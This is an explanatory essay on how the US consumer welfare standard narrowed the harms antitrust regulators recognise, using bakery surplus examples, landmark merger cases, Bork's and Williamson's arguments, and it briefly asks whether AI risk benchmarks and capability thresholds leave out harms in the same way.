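# How the consumer welfare standard limited the harms antitrust regulators recognized, and what that suggests for AI risk

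## What a regulator needs before it can act on a harm

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, limits how companies may merge, make agreements with their rivals, or use a dominant position against them. Since the late 1970s, American judges and officials have mostly applied it through the consumer welfare standard, which holds that antitrust should condemn conduct only when it harms consumers, usually by raising prices or reducing output, quality or innovation. Many critics prefer a protection-of-competition standard, which would protect rivalry itself without requiring proof of a final effect on price or output. The dispute is partly about which harms a regulator can recognize and act on. Companies and governments face a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI) as they decide which dangers to define, test for and regulate.

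### The statutes and the theory of harm

Three federal statutes form the core of American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who fix prices can go to prison under it. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers more specific practices, and its section 7 forbids any merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly." The Federal Trade Commission Act, also of 1914, bans unfair methods of competition and deceptive practices. It also created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department.

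The US antitrust statutes are worded generally. Congress left the courts to decide which practices are illegal on the facts of each case, as the FTC explains in its outline of the statutes. Other countries' laws leave a similar gap. May (2023), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that legislation rarely specifies a standard for judging harm, and that agencies and judges usually develop one over time through their decisions.

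Before it can use such a statute, an agency must be able to state and support a theory of harm, an account of how some conduct causes damage. For mergers, *Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis* (2025), from an association of competition agencies called the International Competition Network (ICN), explicitly requires "a coherent theory of harm" but not a rigid checklist. The agency also needs a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones, and enough evidence to satisfy whoever decides the case. May treats these last two needs separately because two countries could define harm identically and still reach opposite results if one demanded much more proof.

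### Surplus, market power and monopsony

Suppose three shoppers in a small town would pay at most $5, $4 and $3 for a loaf of bread, and that a loaf costs $2 to make, including an ordinary return for the baker. If several bakeries compete, the price falls to about $2 and all three shoppers buy. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay, added up over all buyers. Here it is $3 plus $2 plus $1, or $6. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus sellers' profits. The bakeries earn nothing beyond their ordinary return, so total surplus is also $6.

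Now one company buys every bakery within reach. Its most profitable price is $4, at which it sells two loaves and makes $4; at $3 or $5 it would make only $3. The company has market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level and still profit. Consumer surplus drops from $6 to $1. The company gains $4 of the lost $5 as profit. Nobody gets the other $1, because the third shopper, who would have paid $3 for a loaf that cost $2 to make, no longer buys one. Economists call that lost $1 the deadweight loss.

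The choice of measure can decide a case. In the bakery takeover, a regulator who counts consumer surplus sees a loss of $5, while one who counts total surplus sees a loss of $1 and might approve the deal if it also cut costs by more than that. Canada's Competition Tribunal reasoned in roughly the second way about a merger of two propane distributors, Superior Propane and ICG Propane. The tribunal expected prices to rise, as May recounts, but it put the deadweight loss at about 3 million Canadian dollars a year and the savings at about 29.2 million, and it allowed the merger. It reached the same result after an appeal court told it to consider the effects more fully, including those on poorer customers.

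The company that owns all the bakeries is also the only employer for people who know how to run a bread line. This gives it monopsony power, which is market power held by a buyer, in this case a buyer of labor. Say three such workers would take the job for no less than $18, $20 and $22 an hour, and each brings in $24 an hour for the bakery. Competing employers would bid the wage up towards $24 and hire all three. A sole employer that pays everyone the same makes the most by offering $20. It hires two workers and keeps $8 an hour, compared with $6 if it offered $18 or $22. The two workers earn less than they would have with competing employers, and the third has no job.

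Lemley (2026), in *The Implications of Labor Antitrust for Merger Enforcement*, describes the same pattern, in which the employer hires fewer people at lower wages and generally keeps much of the saving as profit. The saving need not make bread cheaper for shoppers. They may even be worse off, since a firm that hires less also produces less.

Few employers are the only one in town, but Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argues that they can still have some power over wages because workers change jobs less readily than shoppers change products. A shopper who dislikes the price of a toaster buys another one, while a worker who wants to escape a small pay cut faces rounds of interviews and may have to sell a house, move the children to a new school and ask a spouse to find other work. Lemley does not suggest that all employers are monopsonists.

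The calculation about loaves leaves out all of the workers' losses. *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard* (Glick, Lozada and Bush, 2026) makes this point about the textbook graph of monopoly. Robert Bork, the legal scholar who introduced the consumer welfare standard, relied on that graph, which covers only the market for the product. Workers have a surplus too, the difference between their pay and the least they would accept, but it belongs to the labor market, which has a separate graph.

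### Three ways a harm can escape

Suppose two industrial bakeries on the edge of a small town propose to merge. They compete with many other bakeries to supply supermarkets across many states, so nobody expects bread prices to rise. But they are the only two employers within an hour's drive for people who operate bread production lines. In this example, the merger would in fact leave those workers' wages 5 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

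A regulator may be unable to act on a harm for three reasons. The legal definition of harm may exclude it. The definition may include it, but nobody measures it. Or officials may measure it but be unable to prove it in the form or time that a court requires. A blind spot is a harm that a regulator can't act on for one of these reasons. No statute or court classifies missed harms this way, but the later sections use these working categories to compare antitrust with AI.

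#### Definition

May works through a hypothetical merger similar to the bakery case. Two firms make the same product and together employ up to 40 percent of the workers in their region. The merger would raise the product's price by 3 to 5 percent and cut costs. Half of the savings would come from labor, partly because the firms would need fewer workers and partly because specialized workers would have fewer employers to choose from and would accept lower pay.

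In May's analysis, a regulator applying a consumer welfare standard would object only to the price rise, which the firms could probably fix by selling the division that makes the product. A protection-of-competition standard would also count the effect on wages, because employers compete for workers, so selling one division might not be enough. If prices did not rise, as in the bakery case, a regulator applying this form of the consumer welfare standard would have no grounds to object.

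Wage cuts can even count in a merger's favor if a regulator treats every fall in costs as a gain in efficiency. But Hemphill and Rose (2018) argue in *Mergers that Harm Sellers* that savings from weaker competition among buyers "are not efficiencies at all." They also argue that harm to the merging firms' suppliers, including workers, is enough for liability without proof of harm to consumers.

The text of the statute supports counting harm to workers. Section 7 (*Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, U.S. Code, 2024) applies "in any line of commerce or in any activity affecting commerce" and does not mention consumers. Lemley concludes that it clearly covers a merger that eliminates competition for workers. So where American enforcers have left wages out, they have done so because of the standard they read into the law. Scholars also disagree about what that standard covers.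 Some define consumer welfare broadly enough to include anyone who trades with the merging firms, although May thinks "supplier welfare" would be a better name for that.

#### Measurement

Even if the agency accepts that wages count, it still has to find out about the bakery merger. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the government before a large merger, and officials then have 30 days to review it. The threshold for notification was $119.5 million in October 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Antitrust Enforcers Revamp Premerger Notification Program* (2024). If the bakery deal is worth $90 million, the companies don't have to report it. This also happens in other industries and countries. The OECD found that many mergers of digital companies fell below the notification thresholds and so avoided scrutiny altogether.

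If the deal is large enough to require a filing, what the regulator learns from it depends on the questions on the form. In June 2023 the FTC proposed adding questions about workers. Each company would have listed its five largest occupational groups, and the two would then have identified the occupations they had in common and counted the workers in each local commuting zone where both employed them. They would also have reported recent penalties for breaking labor and safety laws. The FTC would have identified the bakeries immediately from the answers about occupations and commuting zones.

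The FTC dropped all of these questions from the final form in October 2024. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) explains why one commissioner who voted for the final form wanted them removed. Holyoak grants that a merger could, in theory, lower wages by removing an important alternative employer, especially for specialized workers. But she argues that the government's occupational codes do not define a labor market in the antitrust sense and can be too broad to show who competes for whom. She also knew of no evidence that regulators could learn anything about competition from a record of safety violations. Every question also adds work for the companies that file. The FTC's estimate of the extra work for each filing fell from 107 hours under the original proposal to 68 under the final rule, though the labor questions were only one of many cuts.

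The objection to the codes is serious, because it is hard to tell from an occupational title which other jobs a person could take. Holyoak's broader claim, that no evidence justified asking about labor at all, is harder to assess, because an agency that doesn't ask about workers gives up one way of gathering that evidence. Economists can study wages from other data, but an official with 30 days and a stack of filings is unlikely to start with that data.

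A federal judge in Texas struck down the new form on February 12, 2026, and by February 20 the FTC had appealed and won a temporary stay, as WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) reports. The appeal does not affect the proposed labor questions, because the disputed form never contained them.

#### Proof

Even if the agency knew everything about the bakeries' payrolls, it would still have to persuade a judge. A merger case usually begins by defining the market. The common method is to ask whether a single firm controlling a group of products could profitably raise the price by a small amount, often 5 to 10 percent for about a year. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is wider than that group. For workers, the agency would ask whether a 5 percent pay cut would make so many bakers quit that the cut would be unprofitable. The ICN concedes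 that there is often too little data to run the test with numbers, even for ordinary products. The bakeries' lawyers can reply that bakers could also work in a warehouse or a school kitchen, and because no one has yet cut the bakers' pay, the agency can't observe how many would leave.

In *Labor Monopsony and Antitrust Enforcement* (2024), Albrecht and Auer of the International Center for Law and Economics, who are sceptical of labor enforcement, call harms to workers challenging to prove, especially under the consumer welfare standard. They also raise a problem that better data would not solve. If a merger hurts workers but benefits consumers, someone has to decide how much of the workers' loss the consumers' gain can excuse, and the law has not settled how. A judge might avoid the question by requiring proof that consumers lose too. Hemphill and Rose think consumers often may lose, but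 that the loss can be "infeasible to prove."

Timing makes this worse. Before the merger, the agency has only a forecast. Years later it may have the wage records, but by then the company has closed one plant and moved the ovens. Lemley thinks the government could have blocked Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. The FTC sued later, and in 2025 a federal court declined to hold the company liable.

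Rules of proof can also make a case easier. Most countries treat a price-fixing cartel as illegal without requiring proof of its effect on prices. Under a structural presumption, the judge in the bakery case would similarly infer likely harm from a simple fact, such as the bakeries' combined share of local jobs in the trade, and the companies would then have to rebut it.

The bakery example assumes that the harm is real, but in an actual case nobody knows that in advance. Definitions, forms and burdens of proof also stop claims that are wrong, and an agency that acted on every plausible story would block mergers that hurt no one. It still helps to know where a claim failed, because the remedies differ. If workers' losses do not legally count, adding a question to a form will not help them until the law broadens its definition of harm. Even then, someone would have to collect any missing data.

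### The question for AI

People who manage the risks of AI also have to decide what counts as a harm, how to measure it and how much evidence is enough. Much of the measurement relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark might consist of several hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses, scored by the share of correct answers. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards when a model reaches it. A developer might set one at the point where a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and publish it in a document called a frontier safety framework. Such a threshold gives engineers and officials something definite to check, as prices do in antitrust, but it gives them no reason to look for a harm that nobody has written down or that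 no test can score. Do AI regulators' definitions of risk leave out harms in the same three ways?

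## Antitrust with several aims, 1890 to the 1960s

The phrase "consumer welfare" first appeared in a Supreme Court antitrust opinion in the 1970s. For eighty years before that, judges drew on several ideas of what antitrust was for. By 1966 they were willing to block a merger between two grocery chains that together had 7.5 percent of a city's sales.

### What Congress wanted

Low prices were one of the aims in 1890. Senator John Sherman's draft bill would have outlawed arrangements that tended to raise "the cost to the consumer," although the Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill and dropped those words. But the senators talked at least as much about power and opportunity. Sherman warned of "the inequality of condition, of wealth, and opportunity" that had grown out of great combinations of capital. Senator Hoar called the monopolies "a menace to republican institutions themselves,"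 and Senator George feared they would "crush out all small men." *An Economic Defense of Multiple Antitrust Goals* (Glick, 2022) reports that discussion of purely economic effects is hard to find in these debates.

The same worries came up in 1914, when a House committee wanted to stop people from sitting on the boards of several large companies at once because it thought such concentrated wealth would eventually endanger the country's institutions. In 1936 Congress went further and passed the Robinson-Patman Act to protect independent shops from chain stores. The FTC had already found that the chains were not monopolists and that chain grocers undercut independents by about 7 percent on average. Congress was therefore protecting shopkeepers from rivals who charged less, though it allowed a large buyer to pay lower prices on proof that it cost less to serve.

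In 1950, the Celler-Kefauver Act amended the Clayton Act to close a loophole. Section 7 had covered purchases of a rival's stock, so a company could avoid it by buying the rival's factories instead. Senator Kefauver argued that if mergers continued, the public would eventually take over the concentrated industries, leading to either fascism or socialism. The evidence for a merger crisis was weaker than his speech suggested. Much of it came from an FTC study of mergers between 1940 and 1947, but two economists concluded in 1950 that those mergers had barely changed concentration. Two of the FTC's own economists soon agreed, as Justice Potter Stewart later noted in a Supreme Court dissent.

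Robert Bork argued that Congress cared only about consumer welfare. Glick and colleagues find that almost no other scholar who has studied the record agrees with him. The historian Gabriel Kolko doubted the speeches for a different reason. He argued that big business shaped much of the early regulation and presented it as a service to everyone else.

The law professor Herbert Hovenkamp and the economist Fiona Scott Morton find that, from the beginning, courts described the harm as restricted output or higher prices. Even Justice Louis Brandeis, a famous opponent of bigness, refused in 1931 to condemn a patent-sharing venture because the government had not tried to show that it restricted production. But courts sometimes recognized other harms. In 1897 Justice Peckham wrote that a combination might lower prices and still do harm by ruining "small dealers and worthy men."

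Speeches are weak evidence of what a majority voted for, and Hovenkamp and Scott Morton are right that price mattered from the start. But the Robinson-Patman Act is harder to reconcile with a concern for consumers alone. Judges had a bigger difficulty because the statutes did not rank the aims. They had no statutory guidance on a merger that would make groceries cheaper but put small grocers out of business.

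### Judging a market by its structure

Economists offered judges a way to avoid that choice in most cases. Edward Mason at Harvard and his former student Joe Bain developed the structure-conduct-performance approach. It held that a market's structure, meaning the number and size of its firms and how hard it is for new ones to enter, largely determines the firms' conduct, such as how they set prices. Conduct then determines performance, meaning the resulting prices, output, profits and innovation. If a town has three bakeries, each knows that the other two will match a price cut, so none has much reason to make one, but fifty bakeries could not keep up that restraint for long.

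Bain tested the idea in 1951 by comparing 42 manufacturing industries. Companies earned higher profits, on average, in industries where the eight largest firms made more than 70 percent of the output. Economists later disputed whether concentration caused those profits. If it did, a regulator could stop at the first step, counting the bakeries and measuring their market shares without forecasting the price of bread. Preserving many sellers would also preserve many independent owners, so the same count could serve the other aims Congress had discussed.

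### Alcoa and Brown Shoe

A structural test still depends on someone's decision about what belongs in the market, as the case against the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) showed. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminum when the government sued it under the Sherman Act in 1937. Too few Supreme Court justices were free of conflicts to hear the final appeal, so it went to a federal appeals court in New York, where Judge Learned Hand decided it in 1945. Hand left out recycled aluminum and counted the metal that Alcoa used in its own products, which gave the company more than 90 percent of the market. He called that a monopoly. Including recycled metal would have lowered the share to about 64 percent, which he doubted was enough. The trial judge's method gave 33 percent, which Hand said was certainly not enough.

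Hand recognized control of the market itself as the harm. The government did not have to prove that aluminum cost too much, and Alcoa's modest profits were no defense. He required more than size, because a company might have a monopoly thrust upon it. Alcoa's had not been thrust upon it, because the company had kept adding capacity before anyone else could enter. Yet a company in a competitive market would also expand to meet demand, and buyers would usually welcome the added supply.

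Brown Shoe, the third-largest seller of shoes in the United States, merged with G. R. Kinney, the eighth-largest, which owned more than 350 stores, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States*. Brown made only about 4 percent of the country's shoes and Kinney about 0.5 percent. In *Brown Shoe Co., Inc., v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court's first ruling on the 1950 amendment, Chief Justice Earl Warren found two harms. Brown could push its own shoes into Kinney's stores and shut out other manufacturers, and the merger would reduce competition between shoe shops in individual cities. The two companies' combined share of women's or children's shoe sales was more than 20 percent in some of these cities but only a little over 5 percent in others.

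Warren thought even 5 percent could matter, because a court that approved this merger might have to approve similar ones by Brown's rivals. The government had to show a reasonable probability that the merger would reduce competition, and it could use market shares and the industry's history of mergers as evidence. Warren wrote that the law protects competition, not competitors. He added that Congress wanted to protect small local businesses and had accepted that "occasional higher costs and prices might result."

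### The 30 percent presumption

A year later, in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court established the first structural presumption in merger law. The second- and third-largest of the 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge. Together they would have held about 36 percent of local deposits, which Justice William Brennan reduced to "at least 30%" to allow for gaps in the figures. The two largest banks' share of the area's banking business would have risen from 44 to 59 percent.

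Brennan held that a merger is unlawful if it gives a firm an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that it is unlikely to harm competition. He set no minimum for an undue share, but he was sure that 30 percent was enough. Several of the economists he cited, including George Stigler, proposed a stricter line of 20 or 25 percent. Stigler's later colleagues at the University of Chicago would attack rules of this kind. The 2023 federal merger guidelines returned to the 30 percent figure.

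Brennan gave practical reasons for the shortcut. The economic data were complex and hard to obtain, and businesses needed to know in advance which mergers were legal. A very broad economic inquiry might also defeat Congress's intent. He saw the harm as falling mostly on small businesses, which could borrow only from local banks. The banks' witnesses said that a dissatisfied customer could go to any of 40 other banks. Brennan replied that customers always have some alternative unless there is an outright monopoly, and that the law was meant to apply before the alternatives disappeared.

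Brennan also refused to weigh the banks' claims that a larger bank could compete with New York banks for very large loans and would help Philadelphia's economy. He answered that if a gain in one market could justify harm in another, every bank in Philadelphia could merge into one and still be smaller than the largest bank in New York. He added that a court could not save an anticompetitive merger "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits," because Congress had already made that choice. On this reasoning, cheaper bread for shoppers could not justify a merger that cut bakers' wages.

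Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, objected that Congress had treated banks differently. The Bank Merger Act of 1960 told banking regulators to consider competition as one factor among several, partly because legislators blamed earlier bank failures on too much competition.

### Von's Grocery and the 1968 guidelines

In 1960 Von's, the third-largest grocer in Los Angeles, bought Shopping Bag, the sixth-largest. The trial court found no reasonable probability that the merger would substantially lessen competition, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Von's Grocery Co.* (1966). Justice Hugo Black noted that the number of single-store grocery owners in the area had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, while chains kept buying other stores. He read the 1950 Celler-Kefauver Act as an attempt to keep "a large number of small competitors in business."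 The government therefore needed to show only that two strong companies had merged in a market with fewer and fewer owners, not that grocery prices would rise.

Stewart's dissent, which Harlan joined, pointed out that none of the purchases in Black's tables involved an independent owner with one store, so those purchases could not explain why such owners were disappearing. Stewart attributed their decline to cars and supermarkets. New chains kept appearing, 173 of them between 1953 and 1962, and the market share of the two largest chains fell from 21 to 14 percent between 1948 and 1958. More than half of the two merging companies' stores were too far apart to compete with each other. The only consistency Stewart could find in the Court's merger decisions was that "the Government always wins."

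Other figures showed the largest grocers gaining market share. According to the U.S. government's *Reply Brief for the United States* (1966), the four largest in Los Angeles County increased their share of sales from 24.6 percent in 1958 to 30.3 percent in 1963. The merger probably accounted for most of that increase, adding about 4.4 points by the figures in Justice Byron White's concurring opinion. But the combined share of the 20 largest also rose by nearly 6 points, and the merger explains little of that because both companies were already in the group. Stewart was right that Black had counted owners instead of analyzing competition, though the market was not clearly becoming less concentrated. The companies and the government agreed on the terms of the breakup in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment* (1967), almost seven years after the purchase.

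The Justice Department set numerical thresholds for this approach in its first merger guidelines, published in May 1968 under Donald Turner, a lawyer and economist whose work Brennan had cited. If the four largest firms had 75 percent or more of a market, the department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two competitors with 4 percent each. In less concentrated markets, the threshold was 5 percent each. The limits were tighter for large buyers. In a highly concentrated market, the department would ordinarily challenge a firm with 15 percent for buying a rival with just 1 percent.

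Von's and Shopping Bag each had less than 5 percent of the market, so their merger would have fallen within the basic limits. A stricter rule applied where the largest firms' combined share had risen by about 7 points over roughly five to ten years. By White's figures, the share of the eight largest grocers in Los Angeles rose from 33.7 to 40.9 percent between 1948 and 1958. The guidelines did not bind the courts, but they let a company estimate its chances before signing a deal.

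### Lower costs and conflicting aims

Under the 1968 guidelines, a merger that would have let two grocers share warehouses and sell food for 3 percent less could not ordinarily be justified by that saving. Turner's department reasoned that companies could usually achieve such savings by growing on their own, and that the savings they claimed were hard to verify. These are serious objections, since the companies making the claims hold most of the evidence. But when the claim was true, shoppers kept paying the extra 3 percent, and nobody had to count that as a cost of blocking the merger.

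Savings could even count against a company. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox, the leading maker of household bleach. One reason was that Procter & Gamble's large discounts on advertising might discourage competitors. In the grocery case, Stewart had warned that people might be less willing to open a business if the law made it hard to sell to a competitor when they wanted to leave.

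The law did not act on all of its aims. None of the four decisions was based on harm to the companies' employees, and none measured political influence. A merger between an insurance company and a hotel chain would create a larger company without changing market share in either industry, so a test based on market share could easily miss the danger that Kefauver had described. But size may be a poor guide to political power. Judge Douglas Ginsburg of the federal appeals court in Washington points out that car dealers regularly defeat car manufacturers in state legislatures.

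Ginsburg, in *Wither the Consumer Welfare Standard?*, complains that the courts of this period served "various, conflicting societal goals." The grocery case supports him, because Black and Stewart quoted the same opinion, Hand's in Alcoa, in support of opposite results. Black quoted Hand's remark that the antitrust laws aimed to preserve an industry of small firms "for its own sake and in spite of possible cost." Stewart quoted Hand's warning, a page later, that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins."

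The charge is weaker against the Philadelphia decision, in which Brennan gave companies a fairly clear rule and explained why he would not balance one goal against another. The reason for condemning a merger as small as Von's in Los Angeles was less clear. Ginsburg considers the later acceptance of a single purpose a victory for economic rationality and the rule of law. He gives part of the credit to Richard Posner, who had argued the government's case against Von's as a young lawyer.

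## How one economic definition of harm took over, 1960s to 1982

In 1966, the year of the Von's decision, Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale, proposed that judges stop weighing the interests of small businesses against lower prices. *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* argued that Congress had given the courts only one aim, consumer welfare. The Supreme Court cited Bork for the phrase in 1979, and in 1982 the Justice Department rewrote its merger guidelines to focus on the power to raise prices. But Bork never made clear whose gains and losses "consumer welfare" included, and the answer determines whether some mergers are allowed.

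### Bork's argument

Bork accepted that many senators had worried about farmers and small businesses. But he thought a legislator's reasons for supporting a law could differ from the test the law gives judges. A senator from a farm state might vote to ban railroad cartels because they overcharged farmers. A judge who broke up such a cartel for the sake of consumers would help the farmers too, without considering them separately. Aims such as protecting farmers or small businesses would change a ruling only when they conflicted with consumer welfare, and Bork argued that Congress wanted consumers to win those conflicts. Judges could therefore ignore the other aims.

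Much of his evidence came from the rules that Congress expected the courts to apply. Congress wanted the courts to forbid cartels outright, even those that kept small shops open or gave their owners a shorter working day. It was willing to allow a monopoly that a company had won purely by being more efficient, although such a company ruins its small rivals just as a dishonest one does. Members who wanted to protect farm and labor organizations tried to exempt them from the law. None of these members suggested that judges should balance those groups' interests against those of consumers.

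Bork's point about efficient monopolies is hard to answer if Congress mainly wanted to protect small businesses, but the rest of his evidence is weaker. The Act as passed did not mention farm or labor organizations. Bork also relied on what Senator Sherman had said about a draft that the Judiciary Committee later replaced. He maintained that both drafts had the same policy, but Grandy concludes in *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act* that a consumer welfare standard did not survive the legislative process and that Congress focused, if anything, on how producers behaved. Bork's article also covered only the 1890 law, and Congress was much more explicit about protecting small shops in 1936.

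Bork had another argument, which is still the best one for a narrow standard and would hold even if he was wrong about what Congress intended in 1890. He complained that Judge Hand, in the Alcoa case, had favored an economy of small firms without explaining how much cost was acceptable or which value should take priority the next time they conflicted. Bork compared this freedom to "tennis with the net down." A judge who must name one aim and show how the facts bear on it has less room to decide a case by personal preference.

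Bork developed both arguments in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). The paradox was that a law meant to help consumers often raised prices by protecting inefficient companies. He also denied that rivalry was valuable in itself. Peinert's *The Economics of Reaction* quotes his warning that a law that maximized competition would have to break up almost every business. For example, two bakers who open a shop together stop competing with each other, but the town may get more bread. Bork wanted the law to stop conduct that restricted output and to permit conduct that made companies more efficient. He would have kept the bans on price-fixing cartels and on mergers that created monopolies, but allowed most restrictions that manufacturers place on their dealers.

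### Williamson's trade-off

Some mergers both restrict output and make companies more efficient. In *Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (1968), Oliver Williamson, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, showed how to compare the two effects.

Suppose the demand for a product is P = 100 - Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units buyers want. Two companies make the product at a cost of $40 a unit, and competition keeps the price at $40, so buyers take 60 units. The companies then merge. Their cost falls to $36, and they raise the price to $44. They can't charge more because buyers could import the product for $44.

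| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | $40 | $36 | -$4 |
| Price | $40 | $44 | +$4 |
| Units sold | 60 | 56 | -4 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,800 | $1,568 | -$232 |
| Profit | $0 | $448 | +$448 |
| Total surplus | $1,800 | $2,016 | +$216 |

Buyers lose $232. They pay the company $4 more on each of the 56 units they still buy, or $224 in total, and the other $8 is the deadweight loss on the four units they no longer buy. The company also saves $4 on each of the 56 units it makes, another $224. Total surplus therefore rises by $224 minus $8, or $216. A regulator who counts consumer surplus would block this merger, while one who counts total surplus would approve it.

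The saving is much larger than the deadweight loss because it applies to every unit sold, while the deadweight loss comes only from the lost sales. A saving of about 14 cents a unit would have offset the deadweight loss. Williamson showed that if a market was competitive before the merger, total surplus rises when the proportional fall in cost is greater than ½ × η × (the proportional rise in price)². Here η is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If η is 1, a 2 percent cost saving offsets a 20 percent price increase.

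The rule would still block some mergers. If buyers in the example could not import the product, the merged company would make the most profit by charging $68, and total surplus would fall by $264 despite the lower costs. But total surplus would not drop below its original level until the price rose above about $58, which is 45 percent more than buyers paid before the merger.

Bork had argued that courts did not need to measure efficiency directly, because they could use market shares and other objective signs to tell harmful kinds of merger from efficient ones. Williamson replied that this left the mixed cases unresolved, "which are the hard ones." He also thought that companies should have to prove the savings they claimed, and he took into account that they might have achieved the same savings by growing on their own. He calculated that if the savings were three times the deadweight loss,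 the merger was worth allowing only if that growth would have taken more than four years.

### Consumer surplus or total surplus

Bork's writings support both answers to the example. In 1966 he wrote that Congress had treated consumer welfare as decisive where the interests of producers and consumers conflicted, which would mean the merger should fail. But he also described the goal as maximizing wealth, and in *The Antitrust Paradox* he called consumer welfare "merely another term for the wealth of the nation." His main illustration in the book was Williamson's diagram, which counts the company's $448 as a gain, so under this definition the merger should pass.

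Glick and colleagues report a consensus that Bork meant consumer surplus. But *The Tempting of Antitrust*, a law journal article, lists as a leading criticism of Bork that he switched from consumer welfare to total welfare while still calling it consumer welfare. His use of Williamson's diagram supports the critics. The label also made his position sound more generous to shoppers than his calculations were.

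Robert Lande, an antitrust lawyer, published the best-known reply. In *Wealth Transfers as the Original and Primary Concern of Antitrust* (1982), he reviewed the debates behind the Sherman, Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts and concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to stop companies from gaining the power to overcharge consumers. On his account, the main harm is the $224 transfer from buyers to the company, which Williamson treated as neutral in his calculation.

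Lande's reading would have made cost savings much harder to use as a defense. If the merged company faced no imports, it would charge $50 even if the product cost nothing to make, so no saving could keep the price at $40. But his reading would not have brought back most of the older aims, because it protects buyers from high prices and gives a judge no reason to save a small grocer from a cheaper rival.

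Williamson defended leaving the transfer out by arguing that taxes and public spending redistribute income better than antitrust does, and that a merger's extra profits may go to pension funds as well as to rich investors. The owners in the example could also pay the buyers back their $232 and still be $216 better off, but nothing requires them to, and in practice they won't. Williamson conceded that even a small weight on the distribution of income could sometimes reverse the result. In the example, it would reverse if a regulator gave a dollar lost by a buyer twice the weight of a dollar gained by an owner.

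### What neither figure counts

Suppose the two companies were also the only large employers in their town, and $1 of the $4 saving came from paying workers less for the same work. Williamson's calculation would count this as a $56 saving, but the workers would lose the same amount, so the true gain in total surplus would be at most $160. If the whole $4 came from lower pay, the apparent gain of $216 would become a loss of at least $8. Glick and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether Bork would have counted such pay cuts as efficiencies.

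The merged company might also close one of its two factories. The calculation includes the company's savings on rent and maintenance, but not the sales that shops lose when the factory closes or the town's lost tax revenue.

Political influence is harder to measure in dollars. Williamson thought very large companies raised a serious problem for democracy, but that the problem needed "a different calculus" and that Congress should decide what to do about it. He mentioned a proposal by the economist Carl Kaysen to stop the 50 or 100 largest corporations from growing by merger. He also warned that transfers from consumers to companies could cause social discontent, which would have economic costs of its own. He thought this might be the best reason to distrust companies' efficiency claims.

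These figures leave out even innovation, which the consumer welfare standard includes in principle, because they describe one product at one time. Williamson considered a merger that cut costs by 10 percent, as this one does, but also slowed yearly productivity growth from 3 percent to 2 percent. He calculated that, under his assumptions about interest rates and market growth, the slowdown would cancel the whole saving.

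Williamson listed these gaps and did not expect one diagram to cover everything that mattered about a merger. Bork used the diagram but left out most of the caveats. Defenders of the standard can argue that antitrust doesn't have to deal with wages, local taxes and political donations because other laws do, but that depends on whether those laws address the harms that mergers cause.

### The Supreme Court adopts the phrase

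*Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977) concerned a small television maker, Sylvania, that let each of its retailers sell only from approved locations. A San Francisco retailer brought an antitrust claim after Sylvania refused to let it sell in Sacramento. Ten years earlier, the Supreme Court had held that a manufacturer automatically broke the law if it restricted where dealers could resell goods they had bought. In *Sylvania*, the Court overruled that decision and told judges to examine the effects of each restriction.

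Justice Lewis Powell's opinion drew on work by economists and Chicago-influenced lawyers, including Bork and Posner. Sylvania's restrictions reduced competition among its dealers, but they could help the company compete with other brands. A dealer will spend more on a showroom and repairs if customers can't look at the televisions there and then buy them from a nearby discounter. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the Court had also valued the freedom of independent businesspeople to sell their own goods as they chose in earlier decisions. Powell answered in a footnote that an antitrust policy separated from market considerations would lack "objective benchmarks."

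The phrase "consumer welfare" appeared two years later in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979). Kathleen Reiter had bought a hearing aid and accused the manufacturers of fixing prices. The companies argued that a shopper who overpays has not suffered an injury to "business or property," which the statute requires. The Court disagreed and let consumers sue. Citing *The Antitrust Paradox*, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription."

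Judge Ginsburg (2014), in *Bork's "Legislative Intent" and the Courts*, treats this as the moment when the Court adopted Bork's conclusion, which has been the foundation of antitrust policy ever since. The opinion decided less than that, because it did not define consumer welfare and no small business or worker had an interest that conflicted with Reiter's. She complained that she had paid too much, and most of an overcharge is a transfer from buyer to seller. The Court therefore took a phrase from Bork's book, which was built on Williamson's diagram, and used it to protect consumers from the one loss that counts as neutral in that diagram.

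### Economists in the agencies

Accounts of this change usually credit the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago that included Stigler, Posner and Bork. In *Thinking like an Economist*, the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman gives much of the credit to liberals who wanted government to work better. She describes the spread of what she calls an economic style of reasoning, which is policy thinking built on efficiency, incentives, choice and competition. This style requires little advanced economics. Berman quotes Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst, who wrote in 1963 that he and his colleagues used the simple concepts that "most of us learned as sophomores" (repeated in the LPE Project's *What Could Replace the Economic Style?*).

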